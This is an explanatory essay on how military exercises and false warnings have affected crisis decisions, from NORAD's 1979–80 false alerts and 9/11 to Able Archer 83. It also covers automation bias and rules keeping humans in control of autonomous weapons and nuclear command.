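Some researchers argue that the Vigilant Guardian exercise affected the military response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They point out that staff at the Northeast Air Defense Sector wondered at first whether the hijacking reports were part of the exercise, and that the exercise may have continued well after the second aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 9:03 a.m. Strategic Command was also running a nuclear war exercise, Global Guardian, which planners had coordinated with Vigilant Guardian.

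The 9/11 Commission, however, found that the response was, "if anything, expedited", because the exercise had brought extra staff on duty. The finding is in a note to *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the commission's final report.

The recordings mostly support the commission. oredigger61 counted fourteen possible references to the exercise in 100 minutes, nine of them before the last aircraft crashed. Most of the nine were practical, such as Powell's question and the order to clear the simulated tracks. Three were musings or jokes. In the remaining one, a supervisor demanded that someone get the "friendlies" out of his face. He wanted real friendly aircraft filtered from his display so that he could search for the hijacked ones, but a listener who heard only that fragment could easily have taken it as a complaint about simulated aircraft and counted it as evidence of confusion.

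This evidence has limits. The blog's author worked for the commission, although the recordings are in the National Archives and others can check his count. They cover only one sector and capture only what people said aloud, so they would not show an officer silently discounting a report for a few seconds. It is harder to establish that the exercise speeded up the response than that it did little harm, because nobody knows how quickly an ordinary shift would have reacted. Still, the sector's command post was fully staffed that morning and did not have to call anyone in, and the recorded delays lasted seconds.

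### Unannounced drills

An announced drill shows how well a crew performs when it is ready, but not whether officers will notice an alarm during a handover, how long they take to find the checklist, or who is away from the desk. Hawaii's night supervisor chose to hold the drill at the shift change for that reason, and the idea was sound.

The drill did show that an officer could mistake an exercise for an attack, that the terminal let him act alone, and that the agency had no way to correct itself. Months of practice had fixed none of these problems. But the agency discovered them by alarming the public. The FCC's final report recommended using FEMA's closed test laboratory for regular internal tests. If the terminal had been connected only to that laboratory, the officer could have made the same mistake without alarming anybody outside the room.

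A drill can surprise crews with its timing without deceiving them about whether it is real. Hawaii's script began with "exercise", so the drill could test how fast officers worked but not whether they would hesitate before warning a whole state. The supervisor unintentionally deceived one officer by adding the text of a real alert. Surprise can be harmless when the content is plain, as in the tests of alert codes that American broadcasters must run every week at random days and times. These tests contain only the opening and closing codes, with no warning text to misread.

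Wiley found that other agencies usually scheduled their drills and kept unannounced ones for special circumstances, while Hawaii ran an unusual number of unannounced drills. Each extra drill is another chance for a message to reach people outside the exercise, and frequent drills also lead officers to expect more of them. If an agency runs an unannounced drill every week for ten years, its officers will have taken more than 500 mock calls and perhaps no real one, so they will have good reason to assume that the next call is a drill too.

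The FCC's final report recommended that agencies consider carefully how often they used unannounced drills, supervise them and follow the written procedure. It did not recommend giving them up. In a crew that watches for real attacks, at least one qualified person should also stay out of the drill and keep watching the live data. A small night shift might have nobody to move from the drill to a real event, but the north-eastern sector had people to spare on 11 September. At 8:44 the head of its surveillance team moved a technician to the search for the hijacked aircraft and said the exercise would have to go on hold.

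## Deciding whether an alarm is real, and what may happen before that

Between January 1979 and June 1980, American duty officers held 3,850 missile display conferences, the lowest of three levels of emergency call. None concerned an actual attack. Given that record, the officers had to decide how much to believe the next warning and which precautions to take before they were sure.

### Eighteen months of alarms

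Hart and Goldwater classed 3,703 of the conferences as routine. Some of these followed a real but harmless physical event, and others came after staff had moved or reconfigured a sensor and knew it might give unusual readings. The other 147 conferences dealt with detections that could have been a threat. Four alarms went on to a threat assessment conference, about one for every 960 of the duty officers' conferences, and nobody ever convened a missile attack conference.

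The conferences also became more frequent. Officers held about 129 routine ones a month in 1979 and 360 a month in the first half of 1980. Conferences about possible threats rose from six or seven a month to eleven or twelve. The senators did not explain the increase, but officers may have opened conferences more readily after test data filled their screens in November 1979.

Some alarms came from real missiles. The Soviet Union carried out about 50 to 60 test launches a year, according to *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum to President Carter (Brown, 1980). Duty officers dismissed most of them quickly because the tracks generally pointed in a harmless direction. A few lasted long enough, or looked odd enough, that SAC alerted its crews or had them start engines.

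GAO counted five threat assessment conferences, while the senators counted four. GAO included one on 6 June 1980, when NORAD's engineers reproduced the chip fault on live lines. The senators' count is probably correct, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, reported that officers had kept the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference. GAO's account also seems to contain an error here, since it links the radar at Mount Hebo first to the October 1979 alarm and then to the one in March 1980.

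### How far to believe a display

How likely an alarm is to be real depends on how often real attacks and false alarms each occur. Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence in an attack ÷ chance of the evidence in a false alarm)

Suppose that an attack large enough to fill the screen happens once a century on average, or 0.01 times a year, and that faults and stray test data produce three false displays of a mass raid a year. Nobody can measure the first figure, but the second is close to experience, because American screens showed four false mass raids in the 18 months that the senators counted, or 2.7 a year.

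On these figures, an average year has 0.01 real displays and 3 false ones. The chance that a display is real is therefore 0.01 in 3.01, or about 0.3% (odds of 1 to 300).

The officer then checks the sensors themselves. Suppose they would report nothing in only 1 in 1,000 real attacks, but in 99% of leaks of test data. This is then 990 times more likely in a leak than in an attack, so if they report nothing, the odds of a real attack fall to about 1 to 300,000.

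The result is very different in a crisis where the chance of attack is 1% a day. Three false displays a year average about 0.008 a day, so the chance that a display is real is about 55%. If the sensors detect nothing, that chance falls to about 1 in 800.

| Chance that the attack is real | Display alone | Sensors silent | Sensors agree with the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, 0.01 attacks a year | 0.3% | 1 in 300,000 | 25% |
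| Crisis, 1% chance of attack a day | 55% | 1 in 800 | 99% |

The last column follows from the same assumptions. If sensors detect nothing in 99% of leaks, they agree with the display in the other 1%, so agreement is about 100 times more likely in an attack than in a leak. Even with this confirmation, a peacetime alarm has a three in four chance of being false, because false alarms are so much more common than attacks.

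### When the sensors agree for the wrong reason

The check fails if the test data entered upstream of both the satellite and radar paths, because both then show the invented attack on screen. Agreement between them is as likely in a leak as in a real attack, so it should not change the chance that the attack is real, which stays at 0.3% in peacetime and 55% in a crisis.

An officer who does not know how the data entered the system cannot tell exercise data from real data. In a crisis, he might be 99% sure an alarm is real when the evidence justifies only 55% confidence.

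Something close to this could have happened on 6 March 1980, when a wrongly set switch caused a satellite ground station to send test data as real data. An officer at SAC who compared NORAD's picture with his direct satellite feed would probably have seen the same launches on both. The radars could still have exposed the error, but only some minutes later, when real missiles would have come into view.

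Silence from the sensors can also be misleading if they have stopped working. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of blinding them, rather than the 0.1% assumed above. An attack shown on the displays while the sensors were silent would then be real about 1 time in 6,000 in peacetime, which is still reassuring, but about 6% of the time in a crisis. The officers in November 1979 were therefore right to check that the satellites and their links were working before drawing conclusions from the absence of detected launches.

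The crisis figures also use the peacetime rate of false alarms, which may be too low for a crisis. At Moorestown in 1962, for example, the Cuban crisis had taken away the staff who normally warned the operators about passing satellites. If false displays became ten times as common, the chance that a display was real would fall from 55% to about 11%.

This arithmetic is useful to the people who write the checklists beforehand, since nobody will do it with missiles apparently on the way. They can work out which piece of evidence would change the odds most and have the officer check it first. They can also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If four command posts see the same attack but are all repeating NORAD's data, their four reports are no stronger evidence than one report.

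### Precautions that cannot wait

An officer can reasonably take precautions against an attack that seems unlikely. A precaution makes sense when its benefit in a real attack, multiplied by the odds of an attack, is greater than the loss it causes in a false alarm. At odds of 1 to 300, starting the bombers' engines is worthwhile if the aircraft it would save are worth more than 300 times the loss from a needless start. SAC could easily have believed that the aircraft were worth that much.

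If the sensors detect nothing, the aircraft would have to be worth 300,000 times the cost of an alert to justify one. That is harder to defend once the cost includes accidents, tired crews and the chance that Soviet observers notice. This reasoning fits SAC's rule change after June 1980, which under most conditions required controllers to compare the sensors' direct data with NORAD's before alerting the crews. The comparison probably took a few seconds, because the command post displayed both. It helped less with intercontinental missiles coming over the Arctic, because SAC still relied on NORAD for the radar tracks.

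Brown explained that SAC reacted so quickly because its bombers relied on warning to escape an attack. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, where a surprise attack on their bases could not destroy them. By 1980 it kept them on the ground, so any warning had to raise their readiness. Brown also pointed out that starting engines on the ground was a much smaller step than the earlier permanent airborne alert.

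The steps that might follow a warning differ greatly in what a mistake would cost.

| Step | Can commanders reverse it? | Cost if the alarm is false | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a conference | Yes, immediately | Officers' time and attention | 3,850 times in 18 months |
| Starting bomber engines | Yes, within minutes | Fuel, fatigue and a visible change in readiness | 3 and 6 June 1980 |
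| Launching fighters or command aircraft | Yes, by recalling them | Risk of accident, and activity that a rival may detect | 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980 |
| Launching nuclear missiles | No | Nuclear war | Never on a warning |

Commanders took some of the reversible steps before anybody had assessed the threat. Odom reported the day after the Soviet training launches of March 1980 that SAC had changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m., two minutes before the threat assessment conference opened. The president's airborne command post began to roll in the same minute the conference opened. Five minutes later, the officers knew the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought they might have managed without the conference but that calling it had been prudent.

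Someone also has to call off a reversible precaution. On 3 June 1980 nobody did so in time, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after the all-clear. It stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive. A checklist that starts a precaution automatically should also name the message that cancels it and the people who must receive that message.

Reversible steps are riskier if the other side reacts to them. In June 1980 reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond in kind. One official would not rule out such a "chain reaction" and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards like the American ones.

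### Steps that nobody can take back

The threshold for an irreversible step has to be much higher. Suppose, for illustration, that launching missiles in error would do 1,000 times as much harm as waiting during a real attack. The odds of attack would then have to exceed 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Even a crisis display with agreeing sensors, at 99% in the table above, would not meet that threshold.

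How much a country loses by waiting depends on what would survive an attack. A country whose submarines could still retaliate can wait for better evidence, but leaders who expect to lose most of their missiles, or their ability to give orders, have a reason to accept weaker evidence.

According to a June 1980 Department of Defense fact sheet, summarised by the National Security Archive, forces could take basic, reversible "precautionary measures" on a warning, but NORAD's commander had to determine that the country was "under attack" before they went further. After the first June alarm, NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon's command centre also kept a voice line open continuously so that officers could question each other immediately.

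Senators Hart and Goldwater wanted one officer to judge whether an attack was under way and a different commander to decide the response. Some people had proposed giving SAC the whole warning system, which would have simplified its management. The senators accepted that one command should manage the equipment but opposed merging the two decisions. They admitted that the question had received little or no formal study, though everyone they asked agreed with them. Their instinct seems sound. Unlike a separate assessor, the commander has a strong reason to believe a warning, because his bombers will be destroyed on the runway if he waits and the attack is real.

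### Would people always catch the error?

In his June memorandum, Harold Brown told Carter he was confident that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause, and that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. Three days later the secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, gave the Soviet ambassador a similar assurance, saying that false signals would not create a danger of war because human judgment would intervene.

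The senators agreed with Brown about June 1980. They thought the machines had produced false information, people had correctly recognised it as false, and the United States had not been close to nuclear war. GAO, however, wrote that recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgments may be right, since a false alarm can do diplomatic harm without bringing a launch closer.

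Officers recognised that all four mass-raid alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false, mostly within two or three minutes. But four successes are too few to support the claim of "no chance". Even with a 50% chance of failing each time, officers would get through four alarms without an error about 6% of the time. Adding the 147 conferences on possible threats makes the record look much stronger, because a failure rate of 2% would have produced at least one failure about 95% of the time. Most of those alarms were probably far less convincing than a screen full of missiles, however, so success with them is weaker evidence of how officers would handle a mass-raid alarm.

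Sagan, who argued that luck had helped in 1979 and 1980, also doubted that officials were learning from the alarms. He saw the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that arise when the parts of a complicated system interact in ways its designers did not foresee. In his view, officials who repair one chip can persuade themselves that the system is foolproof while the next failure develops elsewhere. But Brown warned Carter in July 1980 that another, unrelated malfunction might some day cause another false alert, and he wanted to keep relying on people to catch it.

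Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, worried more about how much time those people would have. In the late 1970s American planners made it a regular option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. Blair thought this weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already struck. He also reported that warning failures continued after 1980 without leading to alerts. This favours Brown, because it suggests officers had become better at containing false alarms. It does not answer Blair's main objection, since an officer who can recognise an error in five minutes may still fail if the plan allows him two.

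The senators noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began just after a stray message. Having correctly rejected the false data, the officers might have gone on to reject true data. Checklists help under pressure, but nobody can write one for every sequence of events.

### Two Soviet cases

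The best-known case of human judgment on the Soviet side came in September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a satellite warning centre near Moscow, received an alarm showing five American missiles. He reported it as a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had probably caused the false alarm. Petrov later said he had reasoned partly that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

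He could also look to the ground radars, which showed nothing. Neither clue would have exposed a realistic exercise script for a first strike.

During the 1980s the Soviet Union also developed a system called Perimeter, which may have left much less to human judgment. It was meant for use if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders or cut them off. According to the National Security Archive, the system checked for conditions such as nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the leadership. If these were met, a few people in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos.

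Waiting for explosions is a stronger test than relying on a radar picture, but it makes the decision depend far more on the explosion sensors. If test data reached the sensors' output while a fault cut the lines to Moscow, the crew in the bunker would have nobody to ask whether the explosions were real. When Blair learned of Perimeter, he was uneasy that so much automation left launch orders to so few people.

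### Why a person may simply agree with the machine

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for other evidence, or even when other evidence contradicts it. A person with this bias is still formally in charge but adds little protection.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students carried out a simple simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that announced events that required a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges could not. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it in about two thirds of cases.

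Missile warning officers have more training than students with an hour's practice, but professionals can behave in the same way. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested airline pilots in a simulator, using a false message about an engine fire while the other engine instruments looked normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. Investigators who ask officers what convinced them during a false alarm should therefore compare the answers with recordings where they can.

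The consequences can be fatal when the machine controls a weapon. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the Patriot had worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

Unlike the pilots in the simulator, the American officers of June 1980 doubted the computer almost immediately. One likely reason is that they held a dozen routine conferences a day, so they had often seen an indication on the screen turn out to be harmless. They could also check the computer against the sensors' own readings and with colleagues at other posts.

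Better equipment could remove some of these advantages. In laboratory work from the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people were worse at noticing a machine's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. If engineers eliminate most false indications, the officers who receive the next one may never have seen the system make a serious mistake.

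Trainers can teach crews to keep questioning alarms by including false ones in exercises. The crew would sometimes face a simulated attack and sometimes a simulated fault that looked like an attack, and would have to find out which it was. This needs a separate console, because a simulated fault on a live warning screen would add to the confusion the training is meant to prevent. A simpler precaution is to have the officer note what the sensors show before the system displays its own conclusion. That might take seconds, but it would give a second person an independent record to compare with the system's conclusion.

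Officers can also doubt warnings too much. One who rejected every warning would have been right 3,850 times in a row, and no attack would have exposed the danger of the habit. Trainers therefore have to count how often crews dismiss a simulated attack as well as how often they accept a simulated false alarm.

### What the American weapons directive requires

Governments have written rules that keep people in control of weapons, but these rules cover only part of the problem. The main American one, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

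The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that a weapon can operate autonomously once a person has decided to use it under the applicable rules, so a person need not approve each shot. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive exempts from this review some operator-supervised defences that engage objects, not people. These include defences that protect bases and crewed vehicles from fast or massed attacks, when there is the least time to check whether a target is real.

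Several of the directive's design rules would help keep exercises apart from operations. A weapon's controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. They must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the limits its operators intended, it must stop or prompt them for more input. A display that left an operator unsure whether a missile was live would probably not meet these requirements.

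But the directive covers only weapons, and it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. It would not have covered NORAD's warning computers in 1980, although their output led bomber crews to start their engines. Most decision support systems would also fall outside it, because they leave a person to order the attack.

Some lawmakers want to close this gap. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The Senate's draft has more detailed provisions, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes final passage as uncertain.

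The directive may also have changed. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, issued on 5 June 2026, ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone applying the 2023 text should first check whether the Pentagon has replaced it. By law, the defence secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days.

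The yearly review makes sense because AI systems are changing quickly and the previous revision took more than ten years. CSIS also argues for treating the whole chain of software, from detecting a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring the warning and planning stages under review. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried update could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Shorter testing would matter here because only a test of the complete chain shows whether an exercise label is preserved from the sensor to the weapon.

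America's allies use different words for similar aims, and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares several of their terms. Britain refers to "appropriate human oversight" and, in its wider doctrine, to "meaningful human control". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. These phrases don't specify how long an operator should spend on a warning or which sensors to consult, so a force that adopts them still has to include those details in its procedures.

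### Promises about nuclear weapons

Some governments have made stronger commitments about nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* said that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

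The word "informing" in the American promise is important because stray exercise data do their damage while information is being prepared for a decision. A promise that covered only the final order would allow software to assemble all the information on which a president acts. But these were political statements, not treaties, so a later government can reinterpret or abandon them without breaking international law.

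In 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Its first operative paragraph demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over those systems until nuclear weapons have been eliminated. Although it uses the word "demands", the resolution does not bind states.

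Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against the resolution, according to the United Nations. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear weapons state supported it. Three of the governments that voted against it had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control.

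A state could oppose the resolution without abandoning that promise. It could keep its own officers in charge but not want the General Assembly to set the terms. The United States voted against another resolution on military AI at the same session because it saw that resolution as a step towards "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It may have had the same objection to the nuclear resolution.

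It is harder to say what "control and oversight" would require of a warning centre in practice. On 3 June 1980, a person ordered SAC's bomber crews to start their engines, so the bombers were under human control in that sense, but he had no duty to look at the sensors' readings first.

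## How another state may read an exercise

A rival watching an exercise has no access to the labels, spoken prefixes and mode signs that mark it as an exercise for the participants. The rival's officers see aircraft moving and radio traffic changing, and have to guess why. In November 1983 NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons while Soviet intelligence was looking for signs of a nuclear attack. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the exercise was.

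### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was a yearly command post exercise for NATO's headquarters in Europe. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) includes a summary of the 1983 exercise by the historian of SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe. In the scenario, "Orange", a thinly disguised Warsaw Pact, attacked "Blue", or NATO, on 4 November and used chemical weapons two days later. These events were written into the scenario as background, and the staffs began work on 7 November. NATO's commander asked for political guidance on nuclear weapons that day. The first simulated nuclear strikes, on Orange's satellite countries, did not stop the advance. He requested more strikes late on 9 November, received approval the next afternoon and simulated the launch on the morning of 11 November, when the exercise ended on schedule.

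According to a British intelligence report of March 1984, which the State Department later printed in its official history, NATO had substantially changed the procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war for the 1983 exercise. In previous exercises NATO's forces had been on General Alert from the start, but in 1983 messages sent beforehand moved them, on paper, from normal readiness up through each stage of alert.

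Jones lists other new features. The staffs practised moving to an alternate war headquarters, where they wore helmets, gas masks and chemical suits. Officers also referred to B-52 bomber flights as "strikes" several times. The US Air Force's after-action report called this an obvious slip of the tongue, usually corrected quickly, but expressed concern about how eavesdroppers would interpret it.

Able Archer was also the last part of a much larger series of exercises, Autumn Forge, which did involve troops. American aircraft had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe on 170 flights in radio silence. A Soviet analyst therefore saw a real military build-up followed by headquarters practising nuclear release.

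Some changes made the exercise milder. According to the SHAPE summary, it had less nuclear play than in previous years. The White House also kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and other senior figures out of it, to show that it was only a rehearsal. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, found no evidence for later accounts that Margaret Thatcher took part. Her diary for those days was full of other meetings and included two days in Bonn.

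### The Soviet alert

The fullest published American account of the Soviet reaction comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), an independent body that advised the White House on intelligence. Its staff finished a top secret review in 1990 after more than 75 interviews. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarised the review when the government released it.

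The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than during earlier exercises. From 4 to 10 November, Warsaw Pact air forces stopped all other flying. The board thought this was probably meant to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, later wrote that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response. The board praised his decision but called it "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because Washington had given officers like him no guidance on how Soviet thinking had changed. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not report the halt in Soviet flying until a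 week after it began.

The halt began on 4 November, three days before NATO's staffs started the exercise, so it cannot have been a response to anything they did in it. The British report dates the exercise from 2 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, rejects that date, citing an Air Force after-action report. The earlier date may come from the messages that raised NATO's simulated alert before the exercise. Soviet listeners may have reacted to those messages, to Autumn Forge, or to both. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer on the Soviet General Staff in 1983, told an interviewer that he did not remember Able Archer but had considered Autumn Forge and its troop airlift the most dangerous Western exercises.

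### RYaN, a warning system built on indicators

In May 1981 the KGB's leaders announced a programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. They called it RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It was an early attempt at a decision support system. Agents would collect signs of war, and computers would help analysts weigh them.

*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the programme using the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones, such as finding out how much blood the blood banks held and watching the people who would decide on nuclear use. The eventual catalogue of 292 indicators included activity in the White House parking lot, the treatment of important papers at the US National Archives, and the "preparation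 and conduct of large-scale exercises". Miles also lists the evacuation of museums, the mass slaughter of livestock, and officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls.

Several of these signs would have appeared together in any large NATO exercise. Autumn Forge included a troop airlift, and officers in Able Archer put on protective suits and used new nuclear message formats. An analyst who treated these as separate warnings would have counted one exercise several times.

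A long list also produces alarms by chance. The Stasi could cover 226 of the 292 indicators. If each had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, an average of about eleven would appear each month with no attack in preparation, and an analyst could learn something only from a number well above that. The KGB needed years of records from quiet periods to know what was normal, which it did not have in 1983.

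The KGB's reporting rules made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that stations had to report alarming information even when their own officers doubted it. Moscow took alarm at the reports and asked for more. For example, an officer in London might see lights on late in the defence ministry and think the cleaners were working, but he would report the lights because they were on his list. If Moscow received similar reports from other capitals, it might see a pattern and tell every station to look harder. The London station would then report more lit windows, although nothing in London had changed.

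The KGB used a separate computer model to estimate the balance of power. According to PFIAB, it wanted the model to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far behind that striking first might be justified. Jones and colleagues say the database held 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, and that by 1984 it put Soviet power at 45% of American power. People had to choose each weight, so the result was less objective than its precision suggested. The model also measured something other than an attack, since a bad harvest or a weak economy could lower the Soviet score even if NATO had not moved its missiles.

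*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks at which the KGB presented RYaN, its new system for detecting preparations for a first strike. Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, raised the problem of being deceived by the system's indicators. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, wanted analysts to keep checking whether the events behind the indicators actually amounted to a crisis. He later called RYaN a waste of time.

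### How close did it come?

In its May 1984 estimate, the CIA concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the estimate, thought the Soviets were "rattling their pots and pans" to put pressure on the West. When the State Department had a version prepared for NATO allies, that version left out Able Archer and the Soviet response, so the countries that had taken part in the exercise did not learn from the document how Soviet forces had reacted.

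PFIAB disagreed strongly with the CIA. It thought Washington might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", and had little doubt that the Soviets were really worried. It accused American analysts of assuming that, because they knew the United States would not start a war, the Kremlin must know it too. But the board admitted that it was hard to tell how worried the Soviets were, and it worked almost entirely from Western records.

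Miles found no sign in archives in the former Warsaw Pact countries or in interviews with Soviet officers that Soviet leaders had considered striking first. East German and Czechoslovak reports described the exercise accurately as a rehearsal. An East German overview noted that the nuclear phase served the aims of the exercise and did not reflect how NATO saw the world. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported that nobody there was preparing for war.

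The Soviet leadership's behaviour is the best evidence for Miles's view. The Politburo held an emergency meeting in September 1983, the day after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic business. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was too ill to attend, but his security staff recalled no urgent visits to his bedside. It is hard to believe that Soviet leaders feared a nuclear attack that week and left so little evidence of it.

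Miles also points out that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, when the exercise scenario moved to nuclear use. If Soviet commanders had feared that the exercise disguised a real attack, they would have had the most reason to stay on alert then. However, PFIAB reports that the halt in flying lasted until the 10th, which somewhat weakens the argument.

According to a Soviet General Staff officer, the military also listened to the hourly signal that tested NATO's nuclear release circuits, and believed it would recognise a real order. If so, the Soviets had a source that did not depend on what NATO called the exercise. American officers had a similar advantage in November 1979, when they could check NORAD's display against data directly from the sensors.

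Miles's argument about RYaN is weaker. He shows it was still a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, said that the "central and fundamental decisions" had yet to be taken. The computer therefore cannot have set off a Soviet alert. But the KGB's London station already had orders to look for signs of war, and officers could send worrying reports to Moscow without a finished computer. Gordievsky remembered telegrams on 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases and suggested a countdown to a first strike might have begun. Nobody has found a copy, and KGB officers who were in Washington then do not recall one.

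The argument reopened in 2021, when the State Department published General Perroots's account of the 4th Air Army's alert. Miles replied in War on the Rocks that American intelligence could not settle what the other side had believed, and that only Eastern bloc sources could. That is a fair point about motives, but an intercepted order to prepare nuclear weapons is good evidence of what a unit did, whatever its commanders believed. Soviet officers speaking decades later also had reasons to play down a scare, and most of the relevant Russian archives remain closed. The American record has become harder to consult too. The Washington Post reported in November 2025 that the State Department had removed 15 pages on Able Archer from the online volume without public notice.

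On the available evidence, some Soviet air units in central Europe prepared for nuclear war, but the Soviet leadership was probably not close to ordering one. The larger danger may have been that American forces would go on alert in response. If Perroots had recommended an alert, Soviet officers would have seen real American forces getting ready in the middle of a simulated nuclear war. Even the CIA officials who answered his complaint in 1989 accepted that another officer in his position might have recommended one.

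### Exercises as cover for an attack

Soviet officers had good reason to distrust exercises, because they had used exercises as cover themselves. In 1968, Miles notes, the Soviet Union used Warsaw Pact exercises to move troops into Czechoslovakia before crushing the reform movement there.

Egypt did something similar in 1973. It had repeatedly called up reservists and moved forces towards the Suez Canal. In May Israel responded by mobilising part of its army at considerable expense, but no attack followed. On 1 October Egypt began another exercise, Tahrir 41, due to end on the 7th. It publicly released some reservists during the exercise. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two reports arguing that the exercise was camouflage for war, but his superior did not pass them on. Egypt and Syria attacked on the afternoon of 6 October.

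Israel's analysts had reason to take the exercise label seriously, since it had been accurate every time before. But Egypt controlled the label, and a state can call a deployment an exercise whether it is training or preparing an attack, so the label does not help analysts tell the two apart. If a state treats every announced exercise as harmless, an attacker can also disguise its preparations by announcing one.

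Russia's drills in Belarus before the invasion of Ukraine worked less well as cover. Russia and Belarus scheduled the exercise Allied Resolve for 10 to 20 February 2022, and NATO estimated that Russia had sent about 30,000 troops. The Belarusian foreign minister promised that every Russian soldier would leave afterwards. On the last day Belarus announced that the troops would stay, and four days later Russian forces crossed the border towards Kyiv. The American and British governments had been warning publicly of an invasion for weeks because they had other intelligence. Many other governments, including Ukraine's, still doubted that a full-scale invasion was coming.

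The missed end date was a warning sign in 2022, but watching for one would not have helped in 1973, when Egypt attacked a day before its exercise was due to finish. Analysts can also look for preparations that an exercise does not need. In late January 2022, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine, although a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied it. Blood keeps for only a few weeks, and an army needs little of it for training. The KGB had included blood banks in its RYaN instructions for the same reason, but RYaN was a poor warning system even with this sensible indicator.

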